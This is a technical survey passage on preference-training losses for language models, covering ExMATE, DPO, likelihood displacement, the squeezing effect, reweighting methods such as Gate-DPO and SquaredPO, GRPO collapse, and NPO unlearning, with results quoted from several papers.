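The shared weight has a drawback in long answers. With the other tokens held fixed, the push on a bad token in an answer of T tokens keeps growing as its probability falls, until that probability reaches 1/(T + 1), or about 1% in a 100-token answer. Lowering the probability of one wrong word from 0.1 to 0.0001 in such an answer reduces G by only 7%, so ExMATE keeps penalising a word that the model has already learned to avoid, whereas unlikelihood training would almost have stopped.

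Tuan and Wang also set the reference model's probabilities to 1 in their analysis of DPO. Each pair's weight then depends on how probable the good answer is relative to the bad one, instead of how much training has changed that ratio. With a real reference model, every pair starts at the same weight.

### The same reply in a right and a wrong context

Tuan and colleagues built the CausalDialogue dataset in 2022 from the script of *Fire Emblem: Three Houses*, a role-playing game whose conversations branch according to the player's choices. They also paid crowdworkers to add more branches. The dataset contains about 46,000 utterances.

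The branches supply bad examples without any labelling. In one conversation, the character Lysithea may say either "That sounds like quite a task!" or "Would you like some company?" A reply such as "Yes, I'd love to" fits only the second, and a model can learn this only by using the context.

The 2022 experiments measured how much higher a model's perplexity was on replies from the wrong branch than on those from the right one. ExMATE widened this gap from 2.33 to 2.68 for DialoGPT, a model pretrained on conversations, and from 1.39 to 1.50 for the general-purpose model T5. Perplexity on the right replies barely changed, rising from 18.9 to 19.0 for DialoGPT and staying at 15.4 for T5.

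Crowdworkers rated replies in 100 conversations from 1 to 5, with three raters for each. ExMATE scored higher than maximum likelihood for informativeness (3.74 against 3.60) and for adapting to the context (3.40 against 3.36), but lower for coherence (3.59 against 3.63). Tuan and colleagues attribute the lower coherence to penalising natural sentences, though the differences of 0.04 in coherence and in adapting to the context could easily be noise.

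Tuan and Wang repeated the comparison in 2024 with T5 and added unlikelihood and DPO. They call a model's ability to tell the two contexts apart its agility, which they redefined as the probability of the good answer minus the probability of the bad one. Unlikelihood and ExMATE both raised agility, but only ExMATE also improved perplexity. DPO ended with high perplexity and an agility of about zero.

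The agility measure has a serious weakness when applied to whole replies. Suppose a pair of short replies has probabilities of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, and a pair of longer ones has 10⁻⁵⁰ and 10⁻⁶⁰. The model separates the longer pair far better, but the shorter pair determines the average. On CausalDialogue, the differences were below 10⁻²⁶ before training. The 2022 measure, which is based on perplexity, is less sensitive to length.

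Tuan and Wang attribute DPO's failure to these tiny differences, which they believe make its gradient vanish. But DPO uses the ratio of probabilities, and 10⁻²⁷ is a thousand times 10⁻³⁰ even though the difference between them is tiny. A better explanation is that each token of the reply has almost the same probability in both contexts, so DPO's updates to raise it in one and lower it in the other nearly cancel.

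The comparison also put DPO at a disadvantage in two ways. DPO had no likelihood training of its own, so nothing taught the model to write in the style of the game. The two contexts also differ, so the constant Z no longer cancels and the derivation of the DPO loss no longer holds.

Some independent evidence suggests that DPO struggles with near-identical pairs. Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, trained models to call software tools, using pairs in which the good and bad calls differed by only a few tokens. DPO's gradient shrank towards zero during training, and the log-probabilities of both calls fell.

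A shrinking gradient can also mean that the model has already learned to separate the pairs, because DPO's weight should shrink in that case. The fall in the good calls is harder to dismiss. Cui and colleagues switched to KTO, a loss that scores each answer against a reference point rather than against the other answer in its pair, and did not test ExMATE.

### Two answers to the same prompt

For HH-RLHF, Tuan and Wang used the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of openly available base models. They trained for one pass through the data at one learning rate and tried five coefficients between 0.05 and 5 for each of DPO, unlikelihood and ExMATE.

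DPO achieved the highest agility but made perplexity on the good answers much worse. ExMATE had the lowest perplexity and the second-highest agility, although its lead over the other likelihood-based losses was small. This fits the weights in the two losses, since ExMATE adds a weak penalty to maximum likelihood, while DPO rewards only the gap between the good and bad answers.

Developers normally use DPO after maximum-likelihood training on good answers, which these papers call supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Tuan and Wang also tested this order (SFT+DPO) and a version with ExMATE in place of SFT (ExMATE+DPO). ExMATE+DPO had better perplexity and agility than SFT+DPO.

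Raising α in ExMATE increased agility but lowered the probability of the good answers, so ExMATE improves both measures only at moderate values of α. Raising β in DPO instead reduced agility and helped preserve the probability of the good answers, as expected if a higher β makes the weight fall sooner.

To judge text quality, Tuan and Wang gave GPT-4 a conversation with two replies from the 2.8-billion-parameter models and asked which it preferred. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows roughly how many independent comparisons each result would need to be significant at the 5% level, excluding ties.

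| Comparison | Wins for the first | Losses for the first | Neither | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExMATE v. DPO | 47% | 40% | 13% | 680 |
| ExMATE v. SFT+DPO | 32% | 36% | 32% | 1,630 |
| ExMATE+DPO v. SFT+DPO | 56% | 38% | 6% | 110 |

The abstract gives the last result as "+18% win rate", which is the difference between wins (56%) and losses (38%). The win rate itself is 56%, or 60% without ties, where two equally good models would each score 50%.

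Tuan and Wang do not state how many comparisons they made, so it is unclear whether even the largest gap is reliable. They did find that GPT-4's choices agreed closely with those of human judges, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Whether ExMATE should replace maximum likelihood

Tuan and Wang recommend training with ExMATE instead of maximum likelihood, then continuing with DPO if a lower probability for the good answers is acceptable. None of the three GPT-4 comparisons includes the most direct test of this advice, which would compare text from a model trained with ExMATE with text from one trained by maximum likelihood. ExMATE came close to SFT+DPO, but without a score for SFT alone, it is unclear how much of that result was due to the penalty.

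The comparison of ExMATE+DPO with SFT+DPO is more useful, but ExMATE+DPO was trained on the bad answers in both stages and SFT+DPO only in the second. A longer DPO stage or a different β might have given the same benefit. ORPO would also have been a natural baseline, because it too adds a penalty to maximum likelihood without a reference model.

The perplexity results are not fully explained. Maximum likelihood directly minimises perplexity on the good answers in the training set, so a loss with an extra term can beat it only by generalising better or by making faster progress in a short run. Faster progress is plausible on HH-RLHF, where the penalty strengthens the gradient that raises the probability of good tokens, and training lasted for one pass at a low learning rate. If that is the cause, maximum likelihood could achieve the same improvement with longer training or a higher learning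 rate.

Speed is a less likely reason on CausalDialogue, because the good and bad replies are identical and the penalty reduces how much training raises the probability of their tokens. Perplexity did not improve on that dataset in the 2022 experiments, so the improvement reported in 2024 may depend on training details. ExMATE also had five settings to choose from, while maximum likelihood had only one.

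The nearest thing to a replication is *Towards Safety and Helpfulness Balanced Responses via Controllable Large Language Models* (Tuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which has the same first author. The team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 to follow tags requesting a high or low level of helpfulness and of safety. The good examples were the model's own replies, with tags that matched the scores of two reward models. The bad examples were the same replies with false tags. The team then measured how well the requested levels correlated with the scores of new replies.

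On HH-RLHF prompts, ExMATE raised this correlation from 0.141 to 0.181 for helpfulness and from 0.303 to 0.317 for safety, compared with maximum likelihood on the same data. With reward models not used in training, the correlation rose from 0.106 to 0.130 for helpfulness and stayed at 0.139 for safety. On a separate validation set, ExMATE was slightly better for helpfulness and slightly worse for safety with each of three ways of constructing the training data.

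These gains are small, as expected with a penalty weight of αG. They also concern a narrow skill, since a model can't do the task if it ignores the tags, whereas ordinary fine-tuning does not depend on telling two labels apart. No independent team seems to have tested ExMATE against well-tuned maximum likelihood. The largest models in any of these experiments had about 7 billion parameters.

The evidence justifies trying ExMATE where bad examples already exist, particularly when the same answer is good in one context and bad in another. ExMATE also trains faster than DPO, which Tuan and Wang report took 1.5 to 3 times as long as the other losses because it also has to run the reference model. The evidence is too thin to make ExMATE the default replacement for maximum likelihood.

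## Why the good answer can lose probability too

In many training runs, DPO widens the gap between a good answer and a bad one while making both less likely, because the bad one's probability falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the good answers while training reduces the loss.

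In the simplest case, this looks impossible. Suppose each answer is a single token and training can change the logits directly. One DPO step adds a small amount w to the good token's logit and subtracts w from the bad token's. A token's log-probability changes by the change in its own logit minus the average change over all logits, weighted by probability. That average is w(p_g − p_b), where p_g and p_b are the probabilities of the good and the bad token, so the log-probabilities change as follows:

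- good token: +w(1 − p_g + p_b)
- bad token: −w(1 + p_g − p_b)
- every other token: −w(p_g − p_b)

If each logit could move on its own, the good token's probability would rise by about w p_g(1 − p_g + p_b), which is always positive. But a real model computes all its logits from shared parameters, so an update that lowers the bad answer's probability also changes the probabilities of other answers. When Razin and colleagues trained a model to prefer "Yes" to "No" on a single prompt, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03.

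### When the two gradients overlap

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derived the condition under which the good answer falls. A DPO step moves the parameters by

C(∇ log P_good − ∇ log P_bad),

where C is the step size times DPO's shared weight. For a small step, the change in a log-probability is the inner product of its gradient with this movement:

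- Δ log P_good ≈ C(‖∇ log P_good‖² − ⟨∇ log P_good, ∇ log P_bad⟩)
- Δ log P_bad ≈ C(⟨∇ log P_good, ∇ log P_bad⟩ − ‖∇ log P_bad‖²)

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a gradient, and ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product, which is large when two gradients are long and point the same way. The good answer loses probability if the inner product exceeds the squared length of its own gradient, because the penalty on the bad answer then lowers that probability by more than the good answer's own update raises it. The bad answer gains probability if the inner product exceeds the squared length of the bad answer's gradient. Both failures can't happen in the same step, and to this approximation the margin never shrinks.

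Yuan and colleagues call this coupling "gradient entanglement". They observed both failures on a dataset of forum posts with summaries. As the margin grew, the log-probabilities of good and bad summaries both rose for Mistral 7B and both fell for Llama-3 8B.

The inner product of two gradients is at most the product of their norms, so the good answer's probability can fall only if the bad answer's gradient has the larger norm. Yuan and colleagues found that it often does. One likely reason is that the gradient of a log-probability tends to be larger for unlikely text, and supervised fine-tuning on the good answers usually leaves the bad ones less likely. Answer length may also contribute, because a longer answer adds more terms to the gradient.

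They also showed, in simplified settings, that the inner product grows as the two answers share more tokens, even when the inner products for individual tokens are small or negative. This suggests that much of the entanglement comes from wording unrelated to which answer is better. One of their two proposed fixes applies the loss to only some of the tokens.

### How preferring "No" can promote "Yes"

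Just before the softmax, a language model represents the context as a list of numbers called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, its unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two lists.

Suppose each list contains only one number, a position on a scale from negation to agreement. The good answer, "No", has an unembedding of −1, and the bad answer, "Never", has an unembedding of −2. If training changes only the hidden embedding, a DPO step moves it in proportion to the good answer's unembedding minus the bad answer's, which is −1 − (−2) = +1. The table shows a step of size 0.1.

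| Token | Unembedding | Probability | Change in logit | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good ("No") | −1 | 0.85 | −0.1 | 0.835 |
| bad ("Never") | −2 | 0.05 | −0.2 | 0.044 |
| other ("Yes") | +1 | 0.10 | +0.1 | 0.120 |

The margin between "No" and "Never" grows as intended. But "Never" is more negative than "No", so moving the model away from it moves the model towards "Yes". The gradients are −0.15 for "No" and −1.15 for "Never". Their inner product, 0.17, exceeds the squared length of the gradient for "No", 0.02, which meets the condition Yuan and colleagues derived for the good answer to lose probability.

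Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, and training changes the unembeddings too. Razin and colleagues proved that a similar rule holds in a simplified model that treats hidden embeddings as trainable parameters. The good token loses more probability when its unembedding is closely aligned with the bad token's. Among the other tokens, those that gain the most have unembeddings aligned with the good token's unembedding minus the bad token's, a direction that can be unrelated to the good token's meaning.

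The experiments used prompts that state an opinion and ask whether the model agrees. Each model was first fine-tuned on the good tokens, then trained with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the good token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Good | Bad | Probability of the good token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
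| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

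Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability goes to answers as good as the one that lost it, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. The largest fall in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, was benign because the notable gains went to the same word with different capitalization or a space before it. When the good and bad tokens had similar meanings, probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning. The table gives the lowest probabilities reached during training on single prompts, so it shows that displacement can happen without long answers or a large dataset, but not how large it is in ordinary use.

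### Similar answers and the CHES score

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues developed a score that predicts displacement before training. Consider only the unembeddings. At one position in an answer, the gradient of the log-probability is the list of maximum-likelihood pushes on all the logits, multiplied by the hidden embedding at that position. For two positions, the inner product of the gradients is therefore the inner product of the two lists of pushes times the inner product of the two hidden embeddings. The first factor always lies between −2 and 2, and Razin and colleagues found that it was mostly positive in practice. Replacing it with 1 everywhere gives the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

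CHES = ⟨H_good, H_bad⟩ − ‖H_good‖²,

where H_good and H_bad are the sums of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the good and the bad answer. This has the same form as the condition for the good answer to fall, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. Computing it takes one pass through the data and no training.

To test the score, they ranked the pairs in two preference datasets by CHES and trained models with DPO on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, the good answers gained log-probability when the subset's scores were low and lost increasing amounts as the scores rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had blamed for displacement, did not predict these drops. Neither did the similarity of the final hidden embeddings.

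CHES partly measures length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive, so a longer bad answer adds more positive terms to the score. Pairs with high scores often had bad answers longer than the good ones. Neither of the two alternative measures would have shown how much of the prediction came from length. Razin and colleagues used a length-corrected version of the score in their next experiment.

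### Refusal training that reduced refusals

That experiment was meant to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request in the training set, and another model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal counted as good and compliance as bad. If both answers had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

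Training instead made both models refuse less often. On the training requests, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The results on held-out requests were similar. Both models already refused most requests before training, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. In those pairs, DPO penalised the slightly worse refusal, much as the one-token experiments had penalised "Never" in favour of "No".

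Razin and colleagues prevented the fall by training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made refusals fall again. Adding a maximum-likelihood term for the good answers also stopped the fall, though filtering raised refusals further. Training on pairs labelled by human raters, with answers from many different models, caused no displacement.

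Most of the pairs with high scores had two refusals or two compliant answers. Training on either kind alone reduced refusals. This suggests a simpler rule for such data, keeping only the pairs where one answer refuses and the other complies. That rule needs a clear label for each answer, whereas CHES can rank pairs in datasets that have only preferences.

### The squeezing effect

Entanglement can lower the good answer's probability, but so can the squeezing effect, which arises from the softmax alone. Ren and Sutherland (2024) named the effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* and showed that it occurs even in simple classifiers.

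The gradient ascent penalty pushes the bad token down by 1 − p_b and each alternative k up by p_k. An alternative's probability rises only if its push exceeds the average push weighted by probability. That average is

Σ_{j≠b} p_j² − p_b(1 − p_b),

so an alternative k gains only if p_k is greater than this number.

The most likely alternative always passes the test, because an average of the alternatives' probabilities can't exceed the largest of them, but the others may fail. Suppose the alternatives have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.09, and the bad token has 0.01. The threshold is 0.538 − 0.010 = 0.528, so only the token at 0.7 gains probability. The table shows one step of size 0.1.

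| Token | Before | After gradient ascent | After unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| most likely | 0.7000 | 0.7118 | 0.7001 |
| second | 0.2000 | 0.1935 | 0.1999 |
| third | 0.0900 | 0.0861 | 0.0900 |
| bad | 0.0100 | 0.0086 | 0.0100 |

Under gradient ascent, the most likely token gains about eight times as much probability as the bad token loses. Nearly all of that gain comes from the two acceptable alternatives. If the good answer is the token with probability 0.2, penalising the bad answer makes the good one less likely too.

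The effect depends on the bad token being rare. In the example of the Australian capital, the bad token "Sydney" had a probability of 0.60, and the alternatives had 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. The threshold is −0.175, so every alternative gains probability.

With unlikelihood training, the most likely token is still the only one that gains probability, but the step is scaled by p_b/(1 − p_b), which is 1/99 here. The linear penalty scales the same step by 1/100. A penalty that fades as the bad token becomes rare therefore avoids most of the squeezing, which is worst when the bad token is already rare.

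Where both answers share a context, DPO's pushes on the other tokens cancel and the good token gains probability, as in the opening calculation. But after the first word that differs, the bad answer's tokens follow contexts that the good answer never reaches. There, DPO applies a gradient ascent penalty without a likelihood term, and the penalty's strength depends on the margin rather than on how unlikely the token has become. The penalty concentrates probability on the most likely continuation of the bad answer. Shared parameters can then spread that change to the good answer's contexts.

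*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as two names for one phenomenon, but they can come apart. In the example with "No" and "Never", the good answer was the most likely token and still lost probability, whereas squeezing would have raised it. (That paper traces the problem to directions in which the loss curves sharply, and it changes the optimiser instead of the loss.)

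### Where the probability went

To test their account, Ren and Sutherland trained versions of Pythia and Qwen1.5 with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF and from UltraFeedback. During training, they used 500 of the prompts to measure the log-probability of the good and bad answers, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions, and random strings of words.

Supervised fine-tuning on the good answers raised their probability throughout. The probability of the bad answers and the paraphrases rose slightly at first and then fell. Good answers to other training questions also kept becoming more likely, even though they were wrong for the prompt. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could cause some hallucinations, since a model might answer one question with facts it learned for another.

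During DPO, all the tracked texts became less likely. Paraphrases of the good answer lost probability more slowly than paraphrases of the bad one, so the model was still learning the distinction. To find where the probability went, the researchers went through each good answer and recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position. The sum of these over an answer rose, on average, from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. For comparison, supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the good answers themselves from −130 to −90.

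The rise shows that the model's predictions became much more concentrated, as squeezing would cause. Squeezing may not be the only cause, because any update that makes a model more confident would raise this measure. The tokens are the model's best guesses at each position of an existing text, so together they may not form a sentence that the model would write.

As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland propose fine-tuning on both the good and the bad answers before DPO. This makes the bad answers more likely, so DPO no longer penalises text in the region where squeezing is strongest. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned on good answers alone, winning 47% of comparisons with either ChatGPT or Claude as the judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. After six passes, its win rate with Claude as the judge had fallen to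 54%.

This remedy worked less well in a later test on Pythia-410M with HH-RLHF, reported in *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026). Unrelated texts lost 20 units of log-probability, compared with 28 under ordinary DPO, but the good answers lost 12.2 units, compared with 11.9. This fits the idea of two separate mechanisms, because making the bad answer likely reduces squeezing but doesn't make that answer less similar to the good one.

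The same distinction matters for on-policy training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that on-policy DPO works better than training on a fixed dataset partly because a model's own samples already have high probability, so penalising them causes less squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) similarly attributes squeezing in models that handle images and text to "easy negatives", bad answers to which the model already gives low probability. However, Razin and colleagues also sampled their refusal pairs from the models being trained, and the resulting bad answers were likely but also very similar to the good ones.

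### Three ways to change the weights

The condition for the good answer to fall compares two terms that DPO weights equally. If the good answer has weight d_good and the bad answer has weight d_bad, the good answer rises as long as

d_good ‖∇ log P_good‖² > d_bad ⟨∇ log P_good, ∇ log P_bad⟩.

Adding a maximum-likelihood term increases d_good by a constant. Three methods from 2026 adjust the weights in other ways. In the table, R is the length of the bad answer's gradient divided by the length of the good answer's, g is a number between 0 and 1, and u is the change in an answer's log-probability relative to the reference model. Each method has its own version of the scaled margin, m.

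| Method | Weight on the good answer | Weight on the bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | βσ(−m) | βσ(−m) |
| DPO with reward calibration | √R βσ(−m) | βσ(−m)/√R |
| Gate-DPO | βσ(−m) | g βσ(−m) |
| SquaredPO | βσ(−m)(1 − u_good) exp(−u_good) | βσ(−m)(1 − u_bad) exp(−u_bad) |

Chen and colleagues, whose decomposition of preference losses into two directions appeared earlier, also proposed reward calibration, which gives the good and bad answers separate weights, d_good and d_bad. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. When ρ is positive, as it usually is, the good answer doesn't lose probability and the bad one doesn't gain any exactly when d_good/d_bad lies between ρR and R/ρ. They call this range the disentanglement band. DPO's ratio is always 1, so it falls outside the band whenever ρR is greater than 1.

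Reward calibration sets the ratio to R, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. This gives both gradients equal influence whatever their lengths, much like the normalised gradients that Yuan and colleagues suggested. The good answer's change is then proportional to 1 − ρ, which is never negative. If ρ is 1, the band shrinks to a single point and no choice of weights helps. This happens in the example with "No" and "Never", where there is only one number to change, so anything that makes "No" more likely also makes "Never" more likely.

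The guarantee applies only to small steps and one pair at a time. In practice, Chen and colleagues estimate the gradient lengths from the last layer only and average them over recent steps, so calibration makes the desired behaviour more common but does not ensure it.

On Mistral-7B, calibration raised DPO's average score on six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. Most of that gain made up for a failed run, since several other losses scored about 36 without calibration. Calibration changed their averages by between −0.05 and +0.39. On Qwen2.5-7B, the changes ranged from −0.05 to +1.33, with +0.48 for DPO.

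The failed DPO run on Mistral is also hard to interpret. On three benchmarks, its scores match another collapsed model's to the second decimal place. But on a fourth benchmark, of school mathematics problems, it solved 37.6%, about as many as the models that did not collapse, while the other collapsed model solved none. The Qwen results are probably a better guide to what calibration adds when training already works.

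**A fading penalty.** Mouiche and Bahi keep DPO's loss but multiply the bad answer's part of the margin by a gate:

g = σ(50(G − 0.10)),

where G is the geometric mean of the bad answer's token probabilities, the same quantity that sets the weight of the penalty in ExMATE. A bad answer with a perplexity of 5 keeps 99% of its penalty relative to the good answer's weight, one with a perplexity of 10 keeps half, and one with a perplexity of 20 keeps under 8%. The gate also slows the growth of the margin as the bad answer falls, so the good answer keeps its weight for longer. A second version of the gate replaces G with the tenth percentile of the token probabilities, to detect a few very unlikely tokens in an otherwise likely answer.

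The table shows the change in log-probability on Pythia-410M with HH-RLHF. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin, and Cal-DPO also holds each answer's implied reward near a target.

| Method | Good answers | Unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO, average probability | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gate-DPO, unlikely tokens | +1.3 | −3.9 |

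Gate-DPO reduced the gain in the margin from 14.5 to between 8.5 and 8.9, even though the good answers' recovery would by itself have widened the margin. Good answers became more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. But Cal-DPO came close without a gate, and one of the models, LLaMA-7B, barely had the problem under plain DPO, where its good answers changed by −0.06 on HH-RLHF and +1.13 on UltraFeedback.

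Whether the model writes better answers is less clear. Language-model judges preferred the gated models in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts. Mouiche and Bahi leave human judgements and standard benchmarks to future work.

DPO is derived from an objective that penalises the model's KL divergence from the reference model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with a different divergence. Divergences of this kind sum f(t) over all answers, weighted by the reference probabilities, where t is an answer's current probability divided by its reference probability. For KL, f(t) = t log t, which is smallest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37.

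Pipano and colleagues show why that minimum matters. DPO's loss also follows from a flawed version of the original problem, in which the divergence covers only the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, every solution of the flawed problem gives each answer in the dataset, including the good ones, at most 0.37 times its reference probability. Minimising the loss therefore can't rule out displacement. They prove that f must have its minimum at t = 1 or above to avoid this result, but not that this condition is sufficient.

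The paper's loss, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which has its minimum at 1. It replaces each log-ratio in DPO's margin with log t divided by t. The paper attributes its benefit to stronger regularisation on a good answer that starts to fall. The weights in the earlier table suggest that SquaredPO may also help because it stops training on a pair much sooner. The experiments use β = 0.01. At that value, when the bad answer's log-probability has fallen by 6 and the good answer's hasn't changed, DPO still has 97% of its initial weight, while SquaredPO has almost none. The factor 1 − u also turns negative once u exceeds 1, so the loss pushes a good answer back down if it becomes more than about 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model.

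The results fit this reading. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise forum posts and compared its summaries with those of the untrained model, using GPT-4 as the judge:

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided the damage that DPO did with longer training, but its summaries were hardly better than those of the untrained model. Good answers still lost probability, though less than under DPO. Of the good answers that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% lost more in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. On general instructions, the two methods performed almost equally after one pass. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO, so tuning may improve its results.

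No single experiment compares the three methods. The choice between them probably depends on why the good answer is losing probability. Calibration addresses overlap between the good and bad answers, while the gate mainly addresses penalties on text that is already unlikely. If the two answers mean nearly the same thing, removing the pair may work better than any change to the weights.

### Displacement when a model learns from its own attempts

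Displacement also occurs in reinforcement learning, where the bad examples are always the model's own outputs. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, samples several attempts at a problem and weights each attempt's log-probability by its score minus the group's average. The change in one attempt's log-probability depends on the inner products of its gradient with the gradients of all the others, so the penalties on many similar failures can outweigh the reward for one success and lower its probability.

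Search agents, models that look up information before answering, are especially prone to this problem because successful and failed attempts often begin with the same queries. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts and two succeed, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average score is 0.25, so each success has a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If five attempts start with the same query and only one of them succeeds, that query's total weight is 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.25. Training then makes the query less likely, even though it began a successful attempt. This is reasonable if the query was poor, but harmful if the query was fine and the other four attempts went wrong later.

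Deng and colleagues (2025) studied such agents in *On GRPO Collapse in Search-R1*. They found that the likelihood of both correct and incorrect answers first stagnated, then declined, and finally fell quickly as training collapsed. This decline is harder to explain by squeezing alone, since the model had sampled every penalised answer itself. Deng and colleagues describe a spiral in which lower likelihood leads to less confident answers, which produce larger gradients that reduce likelihood further. They report that training stabilised when they added a penalty that applies only when an answer's likelihood decreases, and only to the tokens responsible.

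### When the fall does no harm

It can be right for the good answer to lose probability. In a preference dataset, "good" often means only the better of two answers, and a model may be able to write something better than both. In the theory behind DPO, the ideal model multiplies the reference model's probability of an answer with reward r by exp(r/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers. An answer whose exp(r/β) is below Z should therefore lose probability, even if it was preferred to the answer it was paired with.

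Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved performance on general instructions, which suggests that displacement there is usually benign. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that the penalty may help a model generalise later in training. A method that keeps the good answers likely is therefore not automatically better, and changes in log-probability are weak evidence without tests of what the model writes.

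The reply is less convincing when the good answer is what developers want, such as a verified proof, working code or a refusal of a dangerous request. Yuan and colleagues also make this distinction, and consider the ideal change unclear for pairs sampled from a model still in training. Even when a mediocre good answer ought to lose probability, DPO has no information about which unseen answers should gain it. In the refusal experiment, the loss fell while the models learned to comply.

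## Training on bad examples alone

DPO's loss includes a good answer whose probability should rise, although it sometimes falls. Some methods train on bad examples alone, so their losses contain no information about what the model should write instead. In unlearning, the removal of specific content from a trained model, the simplest such method soon makes the model write gibberish. In mathematical reasoning, a very similar update has raised accuracy almost as much as training on good and bad answers together. Much of the difference arises because the unlearning method uses a fixed set of texts as bad examples, while the reasoning method uses the model's own latest errors.

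### Gradient ascent on a fixed set

Developers may need a model to forget private information, copyrighted books or hazardous knowledge. Retraining the model without the unwanted texts would work but usually costs too much. A common shortcut is to continue training on those texts with the gradient ascent penalty, log P, in the hope of reversing what the model learned from them.

This penalty has no minimum, and it lowers a token's logit most when the token is already unlikely. Because the set of bad examples is fixed, each pass lowers the logits of the same tokens by about as much as the pass before. Training never converges, and the model gets worse at predicting other text because those predictions depend on the same parameters.

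Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. In their tests, gradient ascent briefly improved forgetting, but then both forgetting and general ability fell quickly. When they asked one model who the first president of the United States was, it replied "narr narr narr" and continued in the same way. The forgetting score fell too because they measured forgetting by comparing the model with one that had never seen the unwanted texts, which still writes normal sentences.

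Adding a maximum-likelihood term on the texts worth keeping helped only partly. The model then named George Washington correctly but continued with "narrated by narrative narrator". Stopping training early can prevent collapse, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when to stop.

### A penalty that fades as the text is forgotten

Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), is DPO with the good answer removed. Let r be the bad answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model, which is the model before unlearning. The loss is (2/β) log(1 + r^β), and its gradient is the gradient of log P multiplied by

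2r^β / (1 + r^β).

At the start r is 1, so the weight is 1 and the first update is the same as under gradient ascent. The weight then shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. A smaller β delays the shrinking, and as β approaches 0, the weight stays close to 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

A simplified calculation shows how much the weight slows training. Suppose that each unit of training lowers a bad answer's log-probability by the answer's current weight. With β = 0.1, the total falls are:

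| Units of training | Fall under gradient ascent | Fall under NPO | NPO's weight at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7.9 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 100 | 29 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 53 | 0.01 |

Once the weight is small, training ten times as long under NPO adds only about 23 to the fall. Zhang and colleagues proved a similar result for two-class logistic regression with at least as many input features as bad examples, and with bad examples that barely overlap. In that setting, the distance from the starting model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent and to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

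The theorem shows that collapse is slower but doesn't rule it out, and Zhang and colleagues think some divergence is probably unavoidable in unlearning. The theorem also measures distance by how far the predictions on the bad examples have moved, so it doesn't cover the harm that matters, which is to predictions on other text.

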